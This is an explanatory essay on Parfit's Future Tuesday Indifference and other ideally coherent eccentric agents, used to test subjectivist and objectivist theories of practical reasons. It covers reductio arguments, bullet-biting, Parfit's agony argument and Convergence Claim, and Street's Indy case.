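# Strange but coherent agents as counterexamples to theories of reasons: when to reject the theory and when to accept the odd verdict

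## Theories of reasons and the strange agents used to test them

Philosophers who study practical reason ask what people have reason to do and what gives them those reasons. One way to test an answer is to imagine an agent with very odd aims, work out what the answer implies about that agent, and ask whether anyone could believe it. The best known such agent, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his own pain as anyone does, unless it will fall on a future Tuesday. Another is a Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who tortures people for fun and sees no reason not to. Parfit took cases like these to refute the view that our reasons come from our desires. Some philosophers who hold that view or a similar one have replied that the odd verdicts are true, and others that a better version of the view avoids them.

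### Reasons, and four theories about them

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude, whether or not it moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts it with a motivating reason, the consideration that guides what someone does. Suppose a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be a normative reason for it even if she never thought of it. Normative reasons can also conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What a person has most reason to do depends on how the two weigh up. In Parfit's case, everyone can agree that the man is moved by the fact that the pain will come on a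 Tuesday, but the dispute is over whether that fact counts in favour of anything.

Subjectivism is the view that all of an agent's reasons ultimately rest on what that agent wants or favours. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, asks whether we value things because they are valuable or whether they are valuable because we value them. Subjectivists think the valuing comes first, at least for a person's reasons. Their view is most plausible in matters of taste. If someone who knows what both are like prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, she has a reason to choose the chocolate, and it is hard to see where the reason comes from if not from her liking it. Few subjectivists count every actual desire, though. A person who wants the drink in front of her because she thinks it is gin and tonic, when it is petrol and tonic, has no good reason to drink it. So subjectivists usually count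 the desires she would have if she knew the facts and had an accurate sense of what each option would be like.

Objectivism is the view that some reasons come from the nature of the thing wanted or avoided, whatever the agent favours. The standard example is agony, which gives everyone a reason to avoid it because of what it is like, even people who don't care about avoiding it. Objectivists can still accept that tastes matter. Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* gives Parfit's explanation that our desires often affect what we will enjoy, and enjoyment is worth having. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit held that bodily likes and dislikes, such as his love of cold showers and other people's hatred of them, are not irrational. But he thought a person's preferences between possible pains were open to criticism, such as a preference for the one that will hurt more.

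The philosopher Sharon Street's Humean constructivism begins with the standpoint of a creature that takes some things to be good or bad, or to call for other things. On her definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for an agent when the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the agent's other judgments about reasons. An agent can therefore be wrong about her reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts Street's example of a woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately but fails to see that only a plane will get her there. She still has a reason to take the plane, because her own judgment commits her to the necessary means. The word "Humean" marks a contrast with Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard, who hold that some moral judgments follow from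 every possible standpoint, which Street denies. She thinks human beings have similar reasons because they share a human nature, and an agent who started from different enough values would have different reasons. Sobel counts her as an ally, though he would rather ground reasons in likings and wants than in judgments.

Allan Gibbard's expressivism is instead an account of what a speaker is doing when she calls something rational. Eriksson (1995), reviewing Gibbard's book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, explains that "rational" has its widest sense there, that of what it makes sense to do, think or feel. Roughly, Gibbard holds that to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it, or, as he later put it, of plans that do. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, identifies this analysis as the claim that ties the book together. Since the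 norms are the speaker's, expressivism alone does not imply that the Tuesday man is rational or that he is irrational. It implies only something about what people are doing when they disagree about him, so it is harder to challenge with this sort of counterexample than subjectivism is.

### Reasoning well and wanting the right things

Procedural rationality is reasoning well from one's aims, which means keeping them consistent, taking the means to them, and correctly predicting what each option would be like. Substantive rationality is having aims worth having. Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?* draws a closely related distinction between structural rationality, or coherence, and substantive rationality, or reasonableness.

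The distinction matters to subjectivists because they want to correct an agent's desires without telling her what to want. Sobel requires the corrections to be procedural, meaning that they must not rule out any object of desire in advance. A theory that counted only desires for worthwhile things would break this condition and become objectivist. Sobel adds that meeting the condition is not enough. A rule that counted only the desires a person has while wearing a hat would not favour any object over another, but it would be arbitrary and would not reveal what she really cares about.

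Subjectivists therefore cannot correct an agent who reasons faultlessly but has terrible aims, at least on the simpler versions of the view. Street calls such agents "ideally coherent eccentrics" because they have bizarre aims but no false beliefs or inconsistencies. Stipulating that they have no false beliefs also simplifies the terminology. A person can act rationally on a false belief and so fail to do what she has most reason to do, but Chappell notes that when an agent knows all the relevant facts, we can use "what is rational" and "what she ought to do" interchangeably.

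The agents are eccentric because ordinary people don't help us tell the theories apart. Ordinary people want to avoid agony, so subjectivists and objectivists agree that they have reason to avoid it. Chappell advises looking for cases in which getting what one wants diverges from happiness and the other things that objectivists think good, and such cases are bound to look peculiar.

### The agents

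Parfit's man is a hedonist who cares equally about all parts of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. His indifference isn't due to false beliefs. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than the alternative, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Nor is he doing penance, toughening himself up or hoping that suffering will make him wise, which Parfit allows as possible reasons for choosing the worse of two pains.

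Suppose that on Sunday the man must choose between two ordeals that differ only in their day and intensity. One scores 9 out of 10 for pain and falls on Tuesday, and the other scores 3 and falls on Wednesday. He gives future Tuesday pain no weight, so he counts the first ordeal as 0 and the second as 3, and he picks the first. (Someone who merely discounted Tuesday pain would pick it only if he gave that pain less than a third of its usual weight.) He knows on Sunday that when Tuesday comes he will be in agony and will wish he had chosen differently. Parfit writes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

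A subjectivist might criticize the man on purely procedural grounds, since treating similar pains differently could count as a kind of inconsistency. But as Chappell says, he could remove the inconsistency by becoming indifferent to all future agony, which would only make his error worse. Parfit's later book *On What Matters* (2011) describes such an agent, who has no desire to avoid future agony even after ideal deliberation. He would give no weight to either the 9 or the 3.

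Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent anorexic, who cannot stand being plump enough to stay alive. The example is hypothetical and does not describe people with the illness. *Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, introduced the coherent Caligula, who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a person who wants to count blades of grass. Sobel adds that she fully understands what friendship and more meaningful work would be like and still prefers the grass, a detail people tend to overlook.

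In the table, the simple desire-based theory is the claim that well-informed, consistent agents have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires they have when they choose.

| Agent | First described by | Stipulated aim | Verdict most people give | Verdict the simple desire-based theory implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with Future Tuesday indifference | Parfit, 1984 | To avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays | Irrational to choose the 9 on Tuesday over the 3 on Wednesday | He has most reason to choose the 9 |
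| Agent indifferent to future agony | Parfit, 2011 | Has no desire to avoid any agony still to come | He has strong reason to avoid it | He has no reason now to avoid it |
| Ideally coherent anorexic | Gibbard | To stay thin, even at the cost of life | She has most reason to eat | She has most reason to starve |
| Ideally coherent Caligula | Gibbard, 1999 | To make others suffer | He has strong reason to stop | He has most reason to torture |
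| Grass-counter | Rawls | To count blades of grass | A waste of time | She has most reason to go on counting |

The fourth column is based on philosophers' reports of what people would say. Without citing surveys, Parfit describes what "most of us" would believe about someone who simply wants to suffer great pain, and Chappell says that "many of us" would probably call the Tuesday man's concerns senseless.

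Some of these agents are also better tests than others. Someone who recoils from Caligula may be condemning him morally, and a subjectivist can do that too. She can grant that he morally ought to stop and deny only that he has reason to. Parfit himself wrote in 1984 that a person with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. The two cases about pain avoid most of this confusion, because the person who gets hurt is the one who makes the choice.

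### One conditional, two conclusions

Let V be the claim that the Tuesday man has most reason to choose the 9 over the 3. The argument against the simple desire-based theory is short:

1. If the theory is true, then V is true.
2. V is false.
3. So the theory is false.

Philosophers call this a reductio, the rejection of a theory because it implies something they take to be plainly false. A reductio in mathematics usually ends in a contradiction, but this kind ends only in something hard to believe, so it is only as strong as the conviction that V is false.

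To bite the bullet is to keep the theory and accept the implication, and that argument is just as short:

1. If the theory is true, then V is true.
2. The theory is true.
3. So V is true.

Both arguments are valid and have the same first premise. The two sides therefore already agree about what the theory implies, and a more careful account of its implications cannot settle their dispute. They disagree about whether V is true. Parfit, who thought our intuitions about pain were as secure as anything in the subject, was more confident that V is false than that any desire-based theory is true. The bullet-biter is more confident in the theory. Philosophers usually approach such disagreements through reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit.

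There are more than two ways to respond, because a philosopher can also dispute the shared premise, or the evidence that V is false:

- Reject the theory. This is Parfit's response, and it leads him to objectivism.
- Deny that the agent is possible as described. The Tuesday man is easy to sketch and hard to fill in, and according to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, Street found two quite different men in the sketch: one whose preferences change at midnight, and one who stays calm through Tuesday's pain. If no possible agent fits the description, the theory implies nothing false about him. (Whether such agents are possible also bears on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal wanted for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.)
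- Accept the verdict. Street takes this line about coherent eccentrics in general, and so is ready to say that a coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture.
- Amend the theory so that it no longer implies V. Sobel builds into ideal deliberation a requirement to care now about what one will care about later. The man will mind the 9 when Tuesday comes, so on Sunday he already has a reason to avoid it.
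- Discount the intuition. Sobel suggests that nearly all actual people share certain concerns, and that this fools us into thinking that nobody could have reason to act without them.

A philosopher can respond differently to different cases. Sobel amends the theory to deal with agony, but for the grass-counter he asks for a fuller description and doubts that we would still reach the usual verdict once we had it. Discounting an intuition also commits a philosopher to less than accepting the verdict does. She may decide that our horror at the Tuesday man's choice is poor evidence about his reasons without having a view on whether he has most reason to choose the 9.

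## Why Parfit treats the intuitions as decisive

Parfit's verdict on the Tuesday man rests on the claim that if one ordeal will hurt more, that is a reason not to prefer it, while its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. In *Reasons and Persons* he also described a less strange person, who cares equally about everything in his next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. If this person must choose between a pain of 3 in the eleventh month and a pain of 5 in the thirteenth, he counts the 5 as 2.5 and picks it. Many real people care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit thought this bias resembled the imagined ones, though it is less obviously arbitrary because it draws no sharp line.

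In 1984 Parfit was attacking a fairly narrow view, that no desire is irrational in itself as long as it doesn't rest on a false belief. A desire-based theorist could answer the example by adding that some desires are irrational and others rationally required, while letting the remaining desires supply our reasons. Parfit took that kind of theory seriously then, but by 2011 he had rejected all desire-based theories. He gave three arguments against them in *On What Matters*, and *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) points out that he called only the argument about agony "decisive".

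### The agony argument

The argument concerns the agent who has no desire to avoid future agony. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A man knows that some future event will cause him a period of agony. Even after ideal deliberation, he has no present desire or aim that avoiding it would serve.
2. He has a reason to want to avoid this agony, and to avoid it if he can.
3. According to subjective theories, all his reasons depend on what would fulfil his present desires or aims, or the ones he would now have after ideal deliberation.
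4. So subjective theories imply that he has no such reason.
5. So subjective theories are false.

T. R. Edward reduces this argument to two premises, that the man has a reason to avoid the agony and that subjectivism entails he has none. The longer version makes it easier to see where a subjectivist might object.

She might object first that the man is impossible, because his state wouldn't be agony unless he badly wanted it to stop. Parfit partly agrees. On his account, a sensation is neither good nor bad in itself, and people have no reason to like or dislike the sensations they do. Someone is in agony when he has a sensation that he intensely dislikes, so nobody can be indifferent to the agony he is in now. But a person can hate a sensation when it comes and still not care beforehand that it is coming. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described such pain as "foreseen but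 not fore felt". The argument therefore has to be about future agony.

Parfit expects hardly anyone to deny that the man has a reason to avoid the agony. Sobel explains why agony makes a better test of subjectivism than morality does. Critics used to complain that subjectivism gives a person with no concern for others no reason to be moral, and many subjectivists accepted this. It is much harder to accept that someone has no reason to mind that he is about to be burnt. Sobel is a subjectivist himself, and he grants that the man has a reason to avoid the agony.

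The remaining claim is that subjective theories cannot supply the reason. A subjectivist could try to supply it in two ways. The first is to say that the man will dislike the sensation, that a dislike is a kind of desire, and that her theory therefore covers it. Parfit denies that dislikes are desires. On his view, a person dislikes the sensation itself but wants not to be having a sensation that he dislikes. He could fulfill that want by losing the sensation or by ceasing to mind it, whereas nothing counts as fulfilling a dislike. A person also cannot now dislike a sensation that he will have next week. Sobel doubts that these contrasts show much, since dislikes could differ from wants about one's own future and still be another kind of desire. He reports that in conversation Parfit put less weight on this point than on the one about time.

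The subjectivist could instead appeal to what the man will want later. When the agony comes he will be desperate to escape it, and she may say that this predictable desire gives him a reason now. Parfit replies that the theories he is attacking don't allow this, because they base a person's reasons on his present desires, actual or idealised. Suppose the man could prevent Tuesday's agony only by taking a pill on Sunday. On these theories, he will have a reason on Tuesday to end the pain if he can, because he will then want to be rid of it. But he has no reason to take the pill on Sunday, because he has no desire then that taking it would serve.

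Parfit knew that a theory of reasons could count future desires. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, he describes people who think that a good life consists partly in getting what one wants at each time, and that everyone has reason to care about living a good life. They can say that the man's later desire to escape gives him a reason on Sunday, whether or not he cares on Sunday. Parfit classes them as objectivists about reasons because they think the man ought to care about his future even if he doesn't. The argument therefore depends largely on the assumption that subjectivists count only present desires. Sobel calls this a stipulation for which Parfit doesn't argue, and he thinks a subjectivist can reject it.

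### Why a subjectivist may not call the preference arbitrary

The philosopher Michael Smith made the procedural criticism of the Tuesday man more exact. He suggested that ideal deliberation makes a person's desires more coherent and unified. The Tuesday man arbitrarily treats future Tuesdays differently from other days, so his desires are less unified than they could be, and deliberation would remove the distinction.

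Parfit answers that subjectivists cannot consistently call the Tuesday man's preference arbitrary. In his view, a preference is arbitrary when nothing about the things compared gives the person any reason to have it. To call the Tuesday man's preference arbitrary, one must claim that he has no reason to mind an ordeal less because it falls on a future Tuesday. But most people also prefer some ordeals to others, namely those that hurt less. To explain why their preference isn't arbitrary too, one must claim that they do have a reason to mind an ordeal less because it hurts less. Both claims are about reasons that come from the nature of the ordeals, and subjectivists deny that there are any such reasons.

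The Tuesday man and an ordinary person each have a rule for ranking ordeals and apply it consistently. The ordinary person says that the day is irrelevant, and the Tuesday man says that on Tuesdays the intensity is irrelevant. If neither day nor intensity counts for or against anything until somebody cares about it, neither person can say that the other's rule uses the wrong feature. The ordinary person can say at most that his rule is simpler.

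Julia Markovits, who defends a form of subjectivism, gives a reason to value that kind of simplicity. She thinks that desires, like beliefs, can be justified by belonging to a coherent web. Parfit replies that conflict between beliefs differs from conflict between desires. If two beliefs conflict, at least one of them is false. But if someone wants to save one person's life and to save another from going blind, and can't do both, there is nothing wrong with either desire. He adds that a person can rationally care about several quite different things that have no common explanation. He also compares two explanations of why we have a reason to want to avoid agony. The first is that we would be having sensations that we intensely dislike, and the second is that wanting to avoid it would make our desires more coherent. Parfit thinks that anyone who believed the first would have no use for the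 second, and he seems right.

In the same reply, Parfit says the strange agents aren't his main objection. His main objection is that subjectivists think nobody can have any reason to want anything for its own sake. Suppose a person remembers being whipped and wants never to go through it again. On a subjective theory, what he remembers gives him no reason to want this. He simply wants it, and his reasons to act follow. Parfit thinks subjectivists have no good answer when asked why the memory gives him no reason, and they face this question even if everyone who has ever lived wants to avoid agony.

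This version of the complaint is harder for a subjectivist to answer, because she can't do it by changing her theory to give the right verdict about odd people. But it also requires readers to accept more. Nearly everyone is sure that the man with the memory has a reason to avoid another whipping. Whether that reason comes from what whipping is like or from his aversion to it is a philosopher's question, and many who are sure he has the reason may have no view about its source. Parfit's own account of agony makes the question harder, since he thinks the state is bad only because the person dislikes the sensation. The strange agent helps because he lacks the advance desire, so if he still has a reason, that desire can't be its source.

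### Self-evidence and mathematics

The agony argument is valid, so how much it should persuade someone depends on how confident they are in its premises. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent confident that the man has a reason to avoid the agony, and 95 per cent confident that subjectivism implies he has none. Her doubts add up to at most 6 per cent, so she should be at least 94 per cent confident that subjectivism is false. If Sobel persuades her that the second premise is only 50 per cent likely, that minimum drops to 49 per cent, even if she is still 99 per cent confident of the first. Parfit's appeal to certainty supports only the premise about agony, so he needs his argument about present desires to support the other.

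Parfit holds that the claim about agony is self-evident, one of the normative truths that people can recognise by understanding them and thinking about them carefully. He doesn't mean that people have a special sense for detecting reasons, or that whatever seems self-evident is true. According to a reader's outline of the chapter (2013), he compares this with sight, where two people can have conflicting visual experiences without vision being worthless. Two people can likewise find conflicting beliefs self-evident, at least until they have reflected carefully. He treats what seems self-evident after such reflection as a fairly reliable guide to the truth.

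Parfit compares truths about reasons with mathematical truths, partly to make them seem less peculiar. In his reply to the philosopher David Copp, he says that some truths about reasons are like logical and mathematical truths in that nobody discovers them by observing the natural world, and accepting them doesn't commit anyone to strange objects. Mathematicians needn't worry that arithmetic would be false if numbers didn't exist, and he thinks people who believe in reasons needn't have a similar worry.

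The comparison also helps with the puzzle of how anyone could know truths about reasons if those truths have no effects. Numbers have no effects either, yet people know a good deal of arithmetic, and pocket calculators reliably give the right sums.

Unlike a theorem, the claim that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid agony has no proof that a doubter could check line by line. It is more like an axiom, and mathematicians have sometimes disagreed about axioms for a long time. Those who reject the axiom of choice can still work out what follows without it, and their opponents agree with them about the results. A subjectivist and an objectivist also agree about what follows from each view, but they still disagree about whether the man has a reason to avoid agony.

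Parfit also treats the intuitions as decisive because he is more certain of them than of the premises behind subjectivism, and any reductio of this kind depends on such a comparison. A subjectivist may start from the premise that a reason must be able to move the person who has it, or that the natural world has no room for truths of Parfit's kind. He thinks no such premise is as certain as the claim that we have reason to avoid agony. Yetter Chappell (2012), who also wrote *Parfit's Ethics*, argues in a similar way against Street in *Knowing What Matters*. He is more confident that even people who favour pain shouldn't torture anyone than he is of any sceptical principle that would cast doubt on this. G. E. Moore made this form of argument famous early in the twentieth century, when he said he was surer that he had hands than that any argument against an external world was sound.

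A sceptic will say that this begs the question, since Parfit uses his beliefs about reasons to vouch for his beliefs about reasons. He has a good answer, which is that some demands for proof are impossible to meet. A despot might order people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. They would fail, and their failure wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. The answer protects Parfit from having to prove that agony matters to people who doubt everything. It doesn't add to the evidence that agony matters, and a subjectivist with a clock of her own could use it as well. (Some philosophers try to find out who made the clock, by asking how evolution shaped our feelings about pain.)

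### The Convergence Claim

Parfit worried much more about disagreement in *On What Matters* than in *Reasons and Persons*. In his review of *On What Matters Volumes 1 and 2*, Mark Schroeder recalls the earlier book's hopeful closing pages, where Parfit says that ethics without religion is very young and that people may one day agree about it as they do in mathematics. Schroeder contrasts this with the later book, in which disagreement has become a threat.

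Parfit sets out the threat as follows. Suppose there were strong reasons to believe that people would still disagree deeply about what matters even under ideal conditions. Anyone who claimed to recognise truths about reasons would then have to think that he could recognise them and the others couldn't. "How could we be so special?" Parfit asks. If so many people lack the ability after doing everything right, it is more reasonable to conclude that nobody has it. He accepts this reasoning and so thinks he must defend what he calls the Convergence Claim. It holds that we would have similar normative beliefs if we all

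- knew the relevant facts that aren't themselves about reasons or values,
- used the same normative concepts,
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and
- were free from distorting influences.

The claim is a prediction about people and could turn out to be false. Parfit didn't have to concede so much. He could have said, as many philosophers who think there are truths about reasons would, that these truths exist whether or not anyone converges on them. But the truths would be little use to him if he had no grounds for thinking he knew them.

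Parfit admits that someone could reason perfectly and have radically different values, but he distinguishes people who exist from people who merely could. He writes that "it is no objection that we might have lacked this ability", just as a person with good eyesight needn't worry that he could have been born blind. As long as the Tuesday man is imaginary, Parfit can use him against subjectivism without weakening his own position. But if informed and reflective people really did believe that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter, and still believed it after hearing every argument, they would count against the intuition he uses to condemn them.

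Yetter Chappell finds that position unstable. He agrees that disagreement with a real person sometimes matters more than disagreement with an imaginary one. If your thermometer reads 20 degrees and mine reads 25, one of them has probably gone wrong, and it might be yours. If I only imagine a thermometer that reads 25, you learn nothing, because only a real thermometer of a similar kind is evidence about what yours ought to read. But under ideal conditions nobody has blundered. The person who favours pain has a different starting point, and both sides know it. We learn from his existence only that his view is coherent, which we could have worked out without meeting him. So if Parfit needn't worry about the imaginary person, he needn't worry about the real one.

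Yetter Chappell thinks that knowing about reasons requires a psychology that responds correctly to them, whatever other people's psychologies are like. If he is right, Parfit could know that agony matters even if the Convergence Claim failed. That makes Parfit's position safer, but it also removes the one outside check he had accepted, which was that he might discover he was wrong about reasons by failing to persuade people who had thought hard about them. On Yetter Chappell's view, someone with badly mistaken values could say exactly the same things in his own defence, and might never discover his mistake however much he reflected. Yetter Chappell accepts this and says that we should be glad not to be that person.

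### Williams and other people who were not persuaded

Bernard Williams was the dissenter who mattered most to Parfit. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates him, could lead him to do it. One of his examples is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has reason to become a soldier because the men of the family always have. Owen hates everything about the army. Williams says that if sound deliberation from Owen's own motives wouldn't lead him to enlist, the family's claim is false or makes no sense. On this view, the man who doesn't care about future agony also has no reason to avoid it, provided that his indifference survives such deliberation.

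Williams was well informed, reflective and familiar with the arguments, so his disagreement seems to count against the Convergence Claim. Parfit replied that he and Williams were using different concepts of a reason. On this reading, when Williams says that a man has a reason to act, he means that the man would be motivated to act after informed deliberation. His theory then amounts to the claim that if informed deliberation would motivate the man, it would motivate him. Nobody disputes this, but it implies nothing about whether agony counts in favour of avoiding it. Sobel notes that Parfit also suspects Richard Brandt and John Rawls of offering disguised tautologies.

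If Parfit is right about this, Williams isn't a counterexample, because the Convergence Claim covers only people who use the same normative concepts. But Williams had met the idea of a reason that doesn't depend on motivation, and had concluded that nobody could explain it. If a philosopher of his ability could work on reasons for decades without grasping Parfit's concept, Parfit needs to explain why it is so easy to miss, especially if ordinary people use it whenever they say that agony gives them a reason. And if a person's refusal to accept that agony gives everyone reasons shows that he lacks the concept, then no informed dissenter could ever count against the Convergence Claim, and it would stop being a prediction.

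Parfit can't explain every disagreement by saying that his opponents use "a reason" in a different sense. He accepts that Markovits uses it in the same sense as he does, to mean a fact that counts in favour of something, so he has to say what else has gone wrong. He writes that he doesn't know why she thinks that what agony is like can't count in favour of wanting to avoid it. He suggests that she may have lost sight of the fact that subjective theories appeal only to present desires, and hopes that the two of them agree more than she believes. Sobel also takes subjectivism to be a substantive claim about what gives people reasons. He and Parfit agree that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony but disagree about why. Disagreements like theirs don't undermine the intuition about agony, but they suggest that careful people can share it without converging on Parfit's theory.

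Friedrich Nietzsche seems to reject the intuition. *Attitudes to Suffering* (2020), an essay on Parfit and Nietzsche, describes how seriously Nietzsche took the value of suffering. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he mocks people who want to abolish it and says he would rather have more. Parfit gives these passages a good deal of attention, since a thinker who really believed that suffering was good in itself would be a hard case for convergence. Nietzsche's words don't settle whether he believed that. Someone could welcome suffering because they think nobody becomes great without it, and still agree that agony which leads to nothing is bad.

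According to a review of *On What Matters Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Parfit was deeply unsettled that Williams, Gibbard, Street, Nietzsche and the naturalist Peter Railton had not found his view compelling. If his arguments were as strong as he thought, such able people ought to have accepted them. In the earlier volumes he had told naturalists and expressivists that their theories were fundamentally mistaken. In the third he tried to show that some of them had been getting at the same truths as he had. He came to think that he and Gibbard had settled their main dispute, because he agreed with Gibbard's suggestion that the best version of Gibbard's expressivism could be combined with his own view. By then Parfit was also insisting that truths about reasons have no weighty implications about what exists, which makes them easier for an expressivist to accept.

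This agreement was about what people are doing when they make claims about reasons, so Parfit and Gibbard could still differ over whether a coherent Caligula has a reason to stop. Street and Parfit disagree about the verdicts too, and would give different answers about a man whose evaluative standpoint really did leave out his future agony. A better understanding of Street's vocabulary wouldn't remove this difference. According to the review, Parfit's peace-making didn't reach every rival view.

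### A reductio that a nihilist could accept

Some dissenters reject the intuition about agony because they are nihilists, who think there are no reasons at all. In their view, neither the indifferent man nor anyone else has a reason to avoid agony. They would have to give up nihilism before they could accept Parfit's argument against subjectivism. Parfit wouldn't have minded, since he thought subjectivism led to nihilism anyway and that if even agony doesn't matter, nothing does. But someone who is unsure whether there are any reasons can't use his argument to decide whether subjectivism is a good account of them.

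In the blog post *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell finds the agony argument persuasive but more ambitious than it needs to be. He suggests looking at what subjectivism requires people to do. In his example, Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy. He knows that the puppy would suffer terribly and that he would feel sick and then loathe himself. But he is firmly determined to torture puppies, and on reflection he endorses this as his supreme goal, ahead of his own future happiness. The simple desire-based theory implies that Bob has decisive reason to torture the puppy and would be going against reason if he refrained.

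Chappell's premise is only that Bob wouldn't be acting contrary to reason if he left the puppy alone. Someone can accept this without believing that Bob has a reason to spare it. Nihilists accept it too, because on their view nothing anyone does is contrary to reason.

| Claim | Objectivist | Simple desire-based theorist | Nihilist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indifferent man has a reason to avoid future agony | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
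| Bob would not go against reason by sparing the puppy | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Parfit's own work contains the materials for this argument. A reader's notes on *On What Matters* (2012) describe a second case in the chapter on agony, of a person whose fully informed desires lead him to pursue a period of future agony. Parfit says subjectivists can't call this person inconceivable, because "we can want what we know will be bad for us." Their theory implies that he is rational to pursue the agony, but a nihilist can agree with Parfit that he would make no mistake by giving up the project. Similarly, the simple desire-based theory implies that the Tuesday man would make an error by choosing the 3 on Wednesday. We can deny that this would be an error without claiming that he has a reason to choose it, and that is enough to reject the theory.

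This makes the premise harder to deny, but it also means that the argument refutes only theories on which the strongest desire settles what a person must do. Someone who held that desires make options reasonable, without making the alternatives unreasonable, could say that Bob may spare the puppy. One of Chappell's commenters pointed to a more developed theory in Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions*, on which the weight of a reason doesn't simply match the strength of the desire behind it. On that theory, Bob's wish not to feel sick gives him a reason to spare the puppy, and that reason might be the weightier one. Chappell answered that we could describe a Bob who doesn't mind feeling sick or loathing himself. The commenter replied that almost any desire would give him such a reason, because sparing the puppy is bound to help with something Bob wants. He conceded that the hard part is getting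 the weights right, and that he wasn't sure he understood Schroeder's account of them.

Bob's case has the same weakness as a test as Caligula's, because people may feel certain that he needn't torture the puppy partly out of moral horror at the idea that he should. Chappell tries to allow for this by making the torture bad for Bob as well. Parfit's second case avoids the problem because the person pursues only his own agony. A subjectivist who wants to keep the simple theory has to say that this person would be making a mistake if he decided to spare himself the agony.

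## Whether the agent is possible as described

Parfit assumes in his arguments that someone could be like the Tuesday man. It wouldn't matter if evolution could never produce such a man, since a theory of reasons is supposed to apply to any possible agent, but the description of him has to be coherent. Parfit gives one sentence to what happens to the man on the Tuesday itself, and Sharon Street asks for more detail in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She considers two accounts of what happens, and the man isn't clearly irrational on either.

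### The man who changes at midnight

Parfit says that on Tuesdays the man cares about his pain in the normal way, so his attitude has to change as Monday ends. On Sunday he books a pain of 9 for Tuesday noon to avoid a pain of 3 on Wednesday. Just after midnight on Tuesday he begins to care about the 9, wants the 3 instead, and would ring the hospital to change the booking. He can predict this on Sunday, so he has to take precautions, perhaps by telling the surgeon to ignore any calls. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a post on Street's paper, Chappell reports Street's description of the result, in which the man's earlier stages plot to make sure that the Tuesday stage suffers, and the Tuesday stage tries to undo the plot.

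Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the body each Tuesday. If so, the man on Sunday seems to be arranging another person's pain for his own benefit rather than acting against his own reasons. That may be a serious wrong, but it is a moral one, which a subjectivist can condemn too. Parfit also allowed for moral criticism here, suggesting in *Reasons and Persons* that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

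It is also unclear whose reasons we are asking about. On Sunday the man's attitudes favour the 9, and on Tuesday they favour the 3. A subjectivist can't settle the matter by declaring that only the Tuesday attitudes count. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, uses a theory that privileges a person's Tuesday desires as an example of an arbitrary theory.

Still, a predictable change of mind doesn't usually turn one person into two. Someone who puts the alarm clock across the room at night expects to want to stay in bed in the morning, and we don't think that a different person wakes up. The Tuesday man keeps his memories, his friends and nearly all his preferences, and he believes that he is the one who will suffer. Parfit's other agent, who is indifferent to all future agony, must also change in this way, since he starts minding when the pain starts. If such a change were enough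 to make him someone else, hardly anyone would ever be imprudent, because the person who suffered from a mistake would so often be someone other than the one who made it. The midnight reading makes the charge of irrationality harder to separate from a moral one, but it doesn't show that the charge is false.

### Indy

Street's other reading removes the conflict by keeping the man's attitude the same all week. He doesn't care about Tuesday pain on Sunday, or even on Tuesday while he is feeling it. She calls this character Indy. He goes through regular psychological cycles, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, and during the part that happens to coincide with Tuesdays he feels detached from any pain. This detachment carries over to how he anticipates and remembers these pains.

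Street argues that Indy no longer seems so obviously irrational when we imagine him in detail. He is calm during the operation, and we may doubt that he is suffering in the ordinary sense. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, are a closer real-life case, since they report that they feel pain but don't mind it.

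Parfit's own account of agony helps Street here. If a sensation is bad only because the person having it dislikes it, then a sensation that would score 9 for badness on a Wednesday scores about 0 for Indy on a Tuesday. So on Sunday he is choosing between a 0 and a 3. An ordinary hedonist with Indy's constitution would make the same booking, and Parfit would have no reason to object.

Indy was supposed to have a strange preference, but he seems to have an ordinary preference and a nervous system that works differently on Tuesdays. Chappell imagines him locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date. One day Indy notices that he has stopped caring about his pain, and he infers that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before any belief about what day it is. Since pain feels different to him on Tuesdays, he may be responding to that difference when he chooses, in which case we can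 learn nothing from his choices about an agent who responds to the day itself.

### The calendar man

Chappell thinks the thought experiment should be about an agent whose psychology is the same every day of the week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. This agent's beliefs about the date matter, so if he wrongly thinks on a Tuesday that it is some other day, pain feels as agonizing to him as it does on any other day.

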